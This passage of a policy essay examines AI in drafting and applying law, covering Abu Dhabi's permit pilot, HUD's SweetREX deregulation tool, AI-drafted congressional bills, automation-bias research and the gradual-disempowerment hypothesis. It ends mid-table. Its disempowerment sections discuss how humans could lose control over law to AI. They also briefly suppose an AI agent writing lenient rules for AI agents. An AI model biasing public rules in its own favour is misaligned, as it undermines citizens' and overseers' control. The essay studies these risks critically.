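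### Food imports in Abu Dhabi

The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a project much closer to rules as code. On 2 November 2026, its government and OpenAI announced the Machine-Readable Government initiative, which converts selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use. The systems then help officials with routine checks, such as whether a permit application meets the rules. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the official account, and Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) attributes the same details to the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

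The first pilot, already in use, handles food imports for the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority. Import checks are a sensible place to start because they repeat constantly and probably depend on documents, dates and permitted limits, much like the raw-milk procedure that New Zealand's team thought suitable for encoding. Speed also matters because fruit loses shelf life while it waits for a permit. Routine approvals that took days could take minutes, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). The government also hopes to use the converted rules to find conflicts between departments and to test proposed changes before they take effect.

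In this project, "machine-readable" could mean fixed code that gives the same answer every time, or tagged text that a language model interprets afresh for each application. CairoScene describes automated compliance checks, which sound like code. But the official account also refers to real-time computation by OpenAI's models, so a model presumably helps process each case as it arrives. Officials could test fixed code once and rely on it until the rule changed. With a model, they would also have to check whether identical shipments always got the same answer.

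Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, so an importer whose refusal cites a single clause can read that clause and dispute the decision. That would be an improvement on Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which cited 95 pages of regulations to people who were losing their cover.

A system can still cite the right clause and reach the wrong answer. Suppose a rule requires yoghurt to have half its shelf life left on arrival. The system might count from the day the container cleared customs instead of the day the ship docked, and refuse a shipment that should have passed. The citation would be correct, so an official glancing at it would see nothing wrong. Nor can an official tell from a citation that the system failed to apply another rule. If a separate regulation exempted samples for trade fairs, a refusal that ignored the exemption would still cite a genuine clause about shelf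 life.

The government says officials remain accountable for final decisions. CairoScene adds that the framework isn't meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or where a case materially affects somebody's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. That exclusion would be unnecessary if an official decided every case, so the framework may allow automatic approval of minor ones. The prospect of approvals "around the clock" also suggests this, since officials would otherwise have to work nights.

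The government plans to extend the system beyond cases like a yoghurt shipment, where automatic approval may be reasonable, to construction permits, business and freelance licences, procurement and staff rules. Refusing a freelancer a licence is surely a decision about eligibility, because the freelancer can't legally work without one. As the system spreads, somebody will have to classify each kind of case as routine or high-stakes, and Danish ministries face the same temptation to call too many of them routine.

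A senior official told Essaid that the partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026 (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026), so the pilot took less than a year to reach real applications. The announcement gives no error rate. The authority could produce one fairly cheaply by running the system on several thousand past applications and having food inspectors examine every case where it disagreed with the original decision. It would also need to check a sample of the cases where they agreed.

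Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the initiative is part of a digital strategy worth 13 billion dirhams (about US$3.5 billion). It will connect to TAMM, an app residents already use to renew identity cards and pay fines. Stanciuc's *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (2026) calls this a model that no democracy can copy. That seems too strong for food permits, which any government could check in the same way. It is more persuasive about lawmaking, because a parliament that has to debate and vote on amendments can't adopt them as fast as a cabinet can.

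### Is a faster rule worth more mistakes?

Officials who want AI to draft rules are responding to real delays. Complex US regulations can take years to write, and outdated rules stay in force in the meantime. There is a respectable argument behind Zerzan's remark to colleagues that "we want good enough," though the remark sounds reckless for a department responsible for aircraft.

Suppose a careful safety rule takes two years to write and then prevents 20 injuries a year. A faster version takes one year, but a drafting flaw makes it 10% less effective, so it prevents 18. Because the faster rule starts a year earlier, its total of prevented injuries stays higher for its first ten years. The agency would probably notice the flaw and correct it long before then.

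The argument fails if the flaw is serious enough for a court to strike the rule down. If the court does so a year after the fast rule takes effect, and the replacement takes two more years, the fast rule will have prevented 18 injuries by the end of the fourth year, compared with 40 for the careful one. A flaw can also reduce a safety rule's effectiveness by much more than 10%. A missing exception or a misplaced decimal point might remove the protection altogether for one kind of aircraft.

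Delay does harm when a new rule adds a protection or removes a pointless burden, but it prevents injuries when an agency is repealing a protection that works. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", which suggests that the department wanted a large number of rules, not just faster ones. Airlines can hire lawyers to read 50 proposals at once, but a small charity for injured passengers may only be able to read two.

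Staff shortages are the other reason to automate. According to ProPublica, the Transportation Department's staff of 57,000 shrank by almost 4,000 in the first year of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argued that this loss of expertise made the plan especially problematic. A drafting tool is clearly useful to a department that has lost so many people, but the department also has fewer people to notice when a draft leaves something out.

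## Can human reviewers keep control of machine-drafted rules?

Officials in the UAE, Abu Dhabi and the US Transportation Department say that people will check what their AI systems produce. Such checks depend on *human oversight*, a person's practical ability to understand, change or stop what an automated system decides. An official with full legal power to reject a draft might still lack that ability if they have only four minutes to read it.

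In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argued that governments keep requiring people to oversee algorithms even though people are mostly bad at it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the same problem under the EU's AI Act. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A review process can worsen this bias if rejecting the machine's suggestion takes more work than accepting it.

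### How SweetREX makes deletion easier

In the summer of 2025, DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as an AI solution for "regulation extermination". Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the slides and the reviewers' instructions through freedom of information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

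The software goes through HUD's regulations one section at a time. It retrieves the statutes that each section cites as its legal basis, judges whether they require the section, and enters YES or NO in a spreadsheet. The department's programme staff then respond to each entry. Their guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, tells them that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". These are their main options:

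| Software's finding | To delete the section | To keep the section |
|---|---|---|
| Statute does not require it | Select "agree". No reason needed, and the review ends. | Select "disagree", write three or four sentences, then review individual clauses. |
| Statute requires it | Select "disagree" and write about one sentence. The review ends. | Select "agree". No reason needed, but then review individual clauses. |

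Suppose a reviewer receives 100 sections marked for deletion and must explain each one she keeps. She is sure that 60 are useless and 10 are needed, but doesn't know enough about the other 30. If she writes an explanation only when she is sure, 90 sections are deleted. If the guide had made keeping the default and required reasons for deletion, 60 would be deleted. Her opinions and legal powers are the same in both cases, so the default determines whether the other 30 sections are kept.

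The software's question, whether a statute requires the rule, also favours deletion, because statutes often allow an agency to regulate a subject without requiring any particular rule. A rule on how landlords must notify tenants might be lawful and useful, but if no statute required it, the software could correctly enter NO. The reviewer may still keep the rule as necessary for another reason, but has to write three or four sentences to do so.

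The guide lists nine criteria for judging regulations, and several are policy questions. One is whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, and another is whether it harms national interests by impeding innovation. A reviewer can rebut a misreading of a statute by quoting the statute, but showing in a few sentences that a rule's benefits exceed its costs is much harder.

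Some mistakes would be invisible in the spreadsheet. The software works from the statutes that the published regulation cites, so it may enter NO if the section is required by an Act that the regulation doesn't cite. The reviewer would see a plausible analysis of the wrong statutes. To catch the error, she would have to know about the missing Act already or redo the research.

SweetREX also drafts the public notice that explains each deletion. Reviewers write an explanation for the draft only when they disagree with the software. When they agree, the published justification comes from the model unless a lawyer rewrites it. Publishing the model's justification carries the same legal risk as the Transportation Department's AI-written preambles.

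DOGE's design has a reasonable defence. Officials who have administered a rule for years may be attached to it, and old rules often survive only because nobody has looked at them. Requiring four sentences in favour of a regulation that binds thousands of landlords is a small demand. According to the slides, agency teams will also "Make All The Decisions". A lead lawyer must sign off on each section, attorneys edit the resulting documents, and the White House office that reviews regulations sees them before publication.

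But these later checks are weaker than they look. Lawyers join the staff's review "at times" and "when they are available". For deletions that staff expect to be uncontroversial, the guide suggests a direct final rule, which skips the usual round of public comment on a proposal. When the public does comment, the same software sorts the comments into arguments for staff to choose from.

Reviewers also have to explain more to keep a section than to delete one. The reverse would be safer. The department can delete a wrongly kept section the next year, but restoring a wrongly deleted one may take a new rulemaking that lasts years, and people lose its protection in the meantime. HUD's regulations, for example, include a ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance.

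### 108 sections a day

HUD used DOGE's AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. That is at least 108 sections per working day. One person reading for eight hours a day would have 4.4 minutes for each section, and a team of ten would have 44 minutes.

The number of reviewers is unclear, and the figure may include sections that the software had analysed but nobody had yet checked. Ten experienced reviewers could manage the pace for short or obsolete provisions, but two could do little more than read the software's summary.

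The default matters more as staff handle more sections per day. To keep 30 sections in a day, they would have to write 90 to 120 sentences, while dropping them would take 30 menu selections.

At least one employee caught errors. In several places, the tool's output included claims that the people who drafted HUD's regulations had misunderstood the law, but the employee said the tool had misinterpreted complicated legal language. This shows that an informed reviewer can overrule the software, but it doesn't show how many similar errors other reviewers accepted.

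DOGE's estimates suggest that it did not understand the work it was speeding up. According to FedScoop, the slides estimated that people would take roughly 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, compared with 2.4 hours using the tool. Thirty-six hours would allow about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the process often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

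The released documents do not show whether HUD rescinded or wrote any rule this way. The department's inventory of AI uses omits the tool, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. Thubron reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the tool to write "100% of deregulations", but also that a White House spokesperson said nobody had approved any plan. SweetREX is therefore good evidence of how an agency might weaken a review while leaving staff formally in charge, but it does not yet show what harm this would do.

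### The lawyers who check Congress's bills

By contrast, lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the ideas of members of Congress into bills and do not have to accept a machine's wording. Their difficulty is the amount of text they receive.

*AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation. Politico's reporter interviewed eight officials who deal with the office or have done so in the past. Someone who had advised the office's lawyers on AI said that the lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write new ones. This is one anonymous adviser's impression, and nobody seems to have published data on how long either task takes.

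It is plausible, though, because of how drafters work. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices before writing anything, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). Wade Ballou, who led the House's drafting office until 2024, gives an example of such a question: whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. If a bill arrives with "tax credit" already in it, the lawyer can't tell whether the sponsor chose a credit or the model supplied the term. The lawyer still has to ask Hussey's questions, and then check every line of a text written without the answers.

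Reviewers can easily miss other errors. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that AI drafts sometimes define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The drafts also cite earlier statutes incorrectly. Staff who use AI to write a bill may learn less about its subject, so the person best placed to answer the lawyer's questions may know less.

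The office already had a heavy workload in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), when it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. It had 68 lawyers in the second year, so each handled an average of about 760 drafts over the two years, or roughly three every two working days. Some were short, but the annual defence bill ran to more than a thousand pages.

In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), the head of the office told a House subcommittee how its staff had changed:

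| | 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 47 | 73 |
| Average experience | 15.5 years | 12.1 years |
| Share with under 10 years' service | 40% | 56% |
| Share with 30 years or more | 19% | 9% |

By Burke's March 2026 testimony, which Stan reports, the office had 78 lawyers, and 58% had served for less than ten years.

Most of the fall in average experience comes from hiring new lawyers. The lawyers' combined experience rose by 21%, from about 730 years to about 880, but the number of bills introduced rose by 43% between the Congress of 2017–18 and that of 2023–24. The lawyers who know an area of law best also have to spend time training new ones in it.

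The number of requests could strain the office more than the poor quality of AI drafts. Suppose the office takes four hours to write a bill and five to repair an AI draft. If every request arrived as an AI draft, its work would grow by 25%. In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, requests rose by 72% over the same period two years earlier, from 3,271 to 5,623. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI, and the number of bills had been growing since well before ChatGPT. But a tool that lets any congressional office produce a bill in minutes is unlikely to reduce the number of requests.

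The office has responded partly by creating a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and do not want legal review. This is sensible for a bill that a member introduces only to make a point. However, a bill written by a chatbot can now receive official formatting without legal review by the office's lawyers, and some bills introduced to make a point are later incorporated into serious ones.

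TaxProf Blog raises the more hopeful possibility that AI might restore some of the drafting expertise Congress has lost, if staff used it to work through policy choices one at a time, as Hussey did with them. Congress had been losing that expertise for decades before chatbots arrived, and from the mid-1990s the House's tax committee required legislative text before it had settled the policy. The House's Comparative Print Suite software also shows how a proposal would change existing law. When it cannot determine where an amendment belongs, it returns an error instead of guessing, so a lawyer knows where to look.

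### How often do reviewers miss a machine's mistakes?

The experiment closest to the SweetREX form is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply a correction when they flagged a figure as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

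SweetREX requires more effort than that experiment did, because four sentences about a regulation take longer than a number copied from a table. But the experiment's participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, while HUD's staff know their programmes and may care about them. Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. An agency that lets its keenest AI users volunteer as reviewers may therefore get the least careful ones.

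Expertise seems to reduce automation bias a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own jobs. Other studies that did so still found bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from online workers doing tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

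Research on people in public service has produced similar findings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with the general public on an identification task with an AI adviser. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. Earlier Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, found no tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert.

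The Dutch result is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who accepts bad advice from software as often as from colleagues shows no automation bias by that measure but still lets the errors through. The important measure for a draft regulation is the total number of mistakes that survive review, which seems to be higher when people review prose.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, even though they were specialists reading the kind of text they deal with at work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts were also generally less accurate when the text contained planted errors than when it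 contained none.

Fluent writing may be part of the reason, since a statute can read smoothly and still have the wrong definition of "state". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) gave authors abstracts of scientific papers to edit, without telling some of them who had written the text. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts than in the human ones, and frequent AI users were no exception. The difference was small, and the AI abstracts may have needed less work.

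The rates vary so much that they matter more than the tool's average error rate. Suppose 100 of HUD's 1,083 recommendations were wrong. If reviewers performed like the cadets, about 8 of those errors would get through, compared with 18 at the general public's rate and between 67 and 75 at the physicians' rate. Reviewing a regulation is probably closer to the physicians' task, because the reviewer has to notice a fault in plausible text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

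### Missing text

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that reviewers can find what a draft leaves out only by redoing the work that the AI tool was supposed to save. They can check a false citation against a legal database, but nothing in the draft points to a missing case or fact.

Reviewers can sometimes catch an omission without repeating the research. A housing lawyer who knows that a rule has always had an exception for shelters will notice when it is gone. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they missed most of both. A lawyer new to housing law would have no memory of the shelter exception, so the share of inexperienced lawyers in the House office matters even though the total number of lawyers there has grown.

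*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as reviewers of AI-written clinical notes and found that they were especially poor at noticing missing information. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including different prompts and several votes per note, made the models' checks usable for single notes. If an agency used one model to draft a rule and another to review it, the second could therefore miss an exception that the first had left out.

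### When AI helps the reviewer

People also approve bad documents written without AI. Los Angeles's main trial court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. In a default judgment, the creditor wins because the debtor has not responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request. In that time, they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements against about 55 pages of documents.

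The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as a debt too old to enforce, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. A single reviewer at HUD would also have had about four minutes for each section, so these error rates are a reason to be cautious about rushed review, with or without a machine.

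Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the original document. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked alone, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that needed a long search through the file, where errors fell by up to 62%.

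This is the best evidence that people can work well with such a tool, but the conditions were favourable. The students had more time than the court's staff. They checked whether specific facts appeared in a closed set of documents, and the highlighted passage usually let them verify the answer quickly. A reviewer using SweetREX has to judge what a statute requires and whether a rule is worth its cost, which no single passage can settle.

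AI may be more useful for checking what people have written. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems caught different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

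A drafting office could run a human-written bill through several models in this way before a lawyer's final reading. The lawyer would already know the bill's purpose and could quickly dismiss false alarms. The time saved would depend on the number of false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If only 70 of 300 warnings identified real errors, an office already handling three drafts per lawyer every two days might stop reading the warnings.

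Supporters of AI drafting can also argue that weak review matters less if the drafts are good. Suppose human drafters leave ten errors in a set of bills and reviewers catch half, so five remain. If a model leaves four errors and less attentive reviewers catch only one, three remain, so the final bills are more accurate. But a model could write an error-free tax credit into a bill whose sponsor had never considered whether a grant would suit people too poor to owe tax. The lawyers would find nothing to correct, and Congress might enact the credit without anyone having chosen it.

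## Could AI-written rules contribute to gradual disempowerment?

A tax credit that nobody chose is a small loss of control, and Congress could replace it with a grant the following year. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that such losses add up, so that people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in the institutions that needed them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Governments, companies and individuals would only have to keep choosing AI over people whenever it was cheaper or better.

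Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to the economy, culture and the state. Law is a small part of their case about the state, and their reasoning about it comes down to six premises:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work, soldiers and everyday compliance.
2. States also depend on the people who draft, interpret and apply the law, and those people can question or soften a bad rule.
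3. AI can take over that work, so states will need those people less.
4. Law that AI writes and interprets may become too complex for people to follow.
5. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, because AI is faster, cheaper or more consistent.
6. The steps are hard to reverse.

If all six hold, citizens could keep voting for governments that have less and less reason to listen to them. In the milder version, people stay prosperous while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. In the extreme version, the legal system becomes "increasingly alien", and nobody can navigate it without a machine's help.

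### Legal disempowerment

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls the legal form of this risk *legal disempowerment* and describes several ways AI lawmaking could damage the rule of law. Rules might change too quickly for people to know the current law. AI judges might give reasons that humans cannot follow, and AI-written rules might demand precautions that no human could take. Rules that adjusted themselves in real time would no longer be general or public, and Kolt would regard them as arbitrary power rather than law.

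Rapid revision could cause trouble even if every rule were clear. Suppose a model revises 5% of a benefits code each month, and a welfare adviser needs three months to learn the code. By the time she finishes, about 14% of the code she started with will have changed (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

In 2020, Hildebrandt saw a danger in code itself, whoever writes it. A legislature enacts words, officials apply them, and a court may later decide that the officials misread them. Code fixes both the interpretation and the application when it is enacted, which removes the separation between legislator, executive and court. It also removes the ambiguity that lets a citizen argue for a different reading. On this view, forty clear lines of Python could weaken people's control as much as a statute that nobody understands. The worry is most serious if the code is the law. While the written text remains authoritative,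 a family that notices the program has ignored its shared-care child can still argue its case.

According to *Is code destined to supersede law?*, Roger Brownsword sees a scenario in which technological disruption is a "game-ender" for law. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI exercises a kind of power that courts cannot classify as legal or illegal, in democracies and autocracies alike. The Michigan and Tennessee rulings count against Veitch's claim, at least for the older software they concerned, because the judges could hold agencies answerable without deciding whether a program can intend anything. The Australian tax case fits the claim better, since the court found that a letter with no human reasoning behind it was not a decision.

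### How well do the premises hold up?

Some historical evidence suggests that states respond to the people they need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly to get skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and that states funded by oil can be less responsive. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to a state funded by taxes from AI. It also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state spends heavily on its citizens but does not let them elect the government, which is closer to the milder version of disempowerment. Norway is harder for the theory to explain, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. A state's dependence on its citizens may matter more for winning political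 rights than for keeping them.

Welfare claimants are a closer test case, because a government depends less on their taxes and labour than on most citizens'. Robodebt showed how badly a government can treat them, but it also led to a royal commission and compensation. Courts and public criticism protected people with little economic leverage, though slowly and incompletely.

The claim that officials restrain the state is most convincing for those who apply the law to individuals, as the Robodebt commission's findings suggest. Drafters have little power to restrain it because there are so few of them. The US House's drafting office has 78 lawyers, and a government that wanted an unjust law could always find a handful willing to write it, whereas it cannot manage without most of its taxpayers. Drafters mainly contribute knowledge, such as when they ask a sponsor whether a tax credit is really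 the right choice. Replacing them with AI would remove very little pressure on the state, but sponsors might no longer be asked such questions.

There is little sign yet that AI is replacing the people who write law. The House office was still adding lawyers as AI-written bills arrived. The US Transportation Department lost lawyers for other reasons, although a drafting tool may make replacing them seem less urgent. Non-AI software had already displaced many of the people who apply the law.

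Nobody seems to have measured whether AI makes law more complex. Bills will probably get longer, because extra pages no longer take any effort to write, but tools like Virginia's and SweetREX would simplify or shorten the rulebook. A shorter and clearer rulebook could still contain fewer decisions that a human had made, so the problem may not be complexity.

The premise that each step is locally reasonable has the most support. A department short of lawyers wants help with drafting, and an importer with a container of fruit wants a permit today. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that institutions that resist these pressures will lose out to those that give in. This claim fits companies and armies better than parliaments. New Zealand's parliament takes 20 months to amend a rates rebate, but that delay won't let a rival country overtake it. The pressure may be stronger in licensing,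 where a business can move to a country that approves permits in minutes.

The last premise, that the steps are hard to reverse, has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. No known benefits or drafting system comes close to meeting that standard. Australia's employment department, for example, paused its unlawful cancellations in July 2024 and has not used that penalty since.

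It would be easier to order a pause than to recover lost skills. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain in which institutions delegate decisions, people's abilities decline, and eventually nobody can challenge the decisions. This is conjecture about a future with much more capable AI, but the early stages are easy to imagine. If the House office started with 78 lawyers, stopped hiring and lost a tenth of those remaining each year, it would have about 27 after a decade (78 × 0.9^10). Rebuilding the office could take another decade, since the average lawyer there had 12 years' experience in 2025.

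### Three outcomes with different evidence

"Disempowerment" can mean that officials use AI to take more power, that officials lose track of the rules, or that AI systems shape the rules according to their own tendencies. People often treat these as the same thing, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

If officials use AI to take more power, control stays with humans, but with fewer of them. An AI system will not normally refuse an order out of personal conviction, as a clerk or police officer might. Kolt also warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish every minor offence, including civil disobedience that people use to resist unjust laws. This could strengthen authoritarian governments and the companies that build the agents. COHUBICOL expects that transferring legal tasks to machines will create "new seats of power".

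There is evidence that officials will misuse automation, but less evidence that AI adds to the danger. Robodebt ran on ordinary software, and SweetREX made it easier for staff to go along with what DOGE wanted mainly because of how its form was designed. Neither case shows that AI gave officials a power they could not have had without it.

Officials losing track of the rules is the best documented of the three. Examples include the Australian change from "must" to "may" and the unnoticed choices in France's housing benefit program. Programmers wrote both systems by hand, so this can happen without AI. It is unclear whether AI will make the problem worse, because a model can produce code faster than anyone can document it but can also explain old code that nobody remembers writing.

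The idea that AI systems will shape rules according to their own tendencies is mostly conjecture, though it could happen without a model having goals of its own. Kolt points out that a few underlying models power most AI agents, so a drafting tool and a judge's research assistant may share the same biases, which he calls a "legal monoculture". Suppose fifty states each write a law, and each drafting team has a 2% chance of leaving out a vital exception. On average, one state leaves it out, and its residents can point to 49 better versions. If all fifty states instead rely on one model that always drafts the law the same way and has the same 2% chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 98% chance that no state makes the mistake and a 2% chance that all of them do.

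Language models show small signs of shared tendencies, such as a bias towards newer Chinese law in nine models. Litvak's results on this are mixed, because the AI reviewers caught different errors but all missed the same seven omissions.

Kolt also suggests that an AI agent might write lenient rules for AI agents, for example on cryptocurrency trading. The nearest real example Kolt gives is the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. It credits several Claude models as contributors, and its first drafts often used their text. But Anthropic invited those contributions, and the document governs a company's product, not the public. There is no known case of a model biasing a public law in favour of AI.

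### Could executable law give people more control?

Legislators already vote on bills whose effects they cannot calculate. With an official encoding, an opposition member could calculate a bill's effects on a thousand households the night before the vote, and a tenants' group could compare its own amendment with the government's, which people have never been able to do with a written statute.

AI might extend these benefits to people who would never run a program. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes AI agents that could alert people to bills affecting them, or even represent them in lawmaking, so that the law comes closer to what people want. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects cheap expertise from AI to help citizens check politicians' claims. David Altman (2026) writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives. This could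 help groups that cannot afford a lawyer, but Altman sees a threat to democracy because political players also use AI to gather signatures and persuade voters.

This case for executable law depends on the government publishing the code it actually uses in a form that outsiders can read, which France had not done for housing benefits. A simulation also covers only the questions somebody thinks to ask. The opposition member would learn which households gain and lose, but not why a clause exists or how a court might read it. The argument strongly supports publishing and testing code, but it doesn't justify having a model write rules that outsiders can't inspect.

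### Were statutes ever readable?

Critics of the disempowerment argument can fairly say that most people lost the ability to follow the law long ago. At three minutes a page, the French tax code would take 175 hours to read. People rely instead on accountants, advice centres and official calculators, and those who cannot afford a lawyer often go without help. A language model that explains benefit rules in plain words at any hour would leave many of them better informed than before.

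But citizens' control over the law has only ever required that somebody outside the government be able to read it. Tribunal members and community lawyers could reject income averaging because they could compare it with the statute themselves. If only AI systems could understand the law, those lawyers could only compare one system's interpretation with another's. A model from a competing company would be some help, though less if the two models had similar training.

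It therefore matters much more if independent experts lose the ability to read the law than if everyone else still can't read it. Nothing so far suggests that AI has made any statute unreadable to these experts.

### Elected bodies keep the vote

A simpler, constitutional objection is that AI systems have no vote in any parliament. Porto Alegre's councillors could have rejected the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote, and they can still repeal it. Unelected lawyers, civil servants and lobbyists have drafted bills for generations, and few people think this makes elections meaningless.

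The Australian change from "must" to "may" shows that legislators can keep all their formal powers while their vote fails to change how the law is applied. The software kept applying the old rule for more than two years. The vote counted in the end because lawyers and the Ombudsman could compare the software with the Act. They could not have done so if the code had been the law, or if nobody had still understood both.

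### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out society's resistance. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and imagine a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

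Recent events give this objection some weight. Transportation Department staff took their concerns to reporters, campaigners obtained SweetREX's instructions, and welfare claimants won settlements. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a related point in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He argued that if people who expected displacement had been told years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than has occurred. He conceded that this optimism could prove wrong if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones.

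People can more easily resist decisions they know about. Robodebt's victims received letters demanding money, but the public gets no such notice when a model selects which amendments a minister will see. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be protected from unemployment but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

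### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, give authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as favouring turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

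Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks such as designing a cancer drug, and accused rivals of repeating slogans. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) says that Axios stood by its report and that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence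 becomes relative to people.

The executives largely agree in public that AI should not govern. But drafting an amendment is part of governing, and a model can do it from start to finish. Congressional staff already use both Claude and ChatGPT for this work. A drafting office could not use either Amodei's distinction or his rivals' slogans to decide which parts of it to keep for its lawyers.

### Signs that would tell the views apart

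Gradual disempowerment would start slowly, so the lack of dramatic change so far does not refute the hypothesis. But a hypothesis consistent with both change and no change needs better tests. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity could be misleading, since it would fall if an agency deleted half its rules without reviewing them. Counting AI-written clauses could also mislead, because a legislature might use AI to draft every law and still make every important choice itself.

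It would be more informative to measure whether people can still understand and change the rules:

| What to measure | If people are losing control | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
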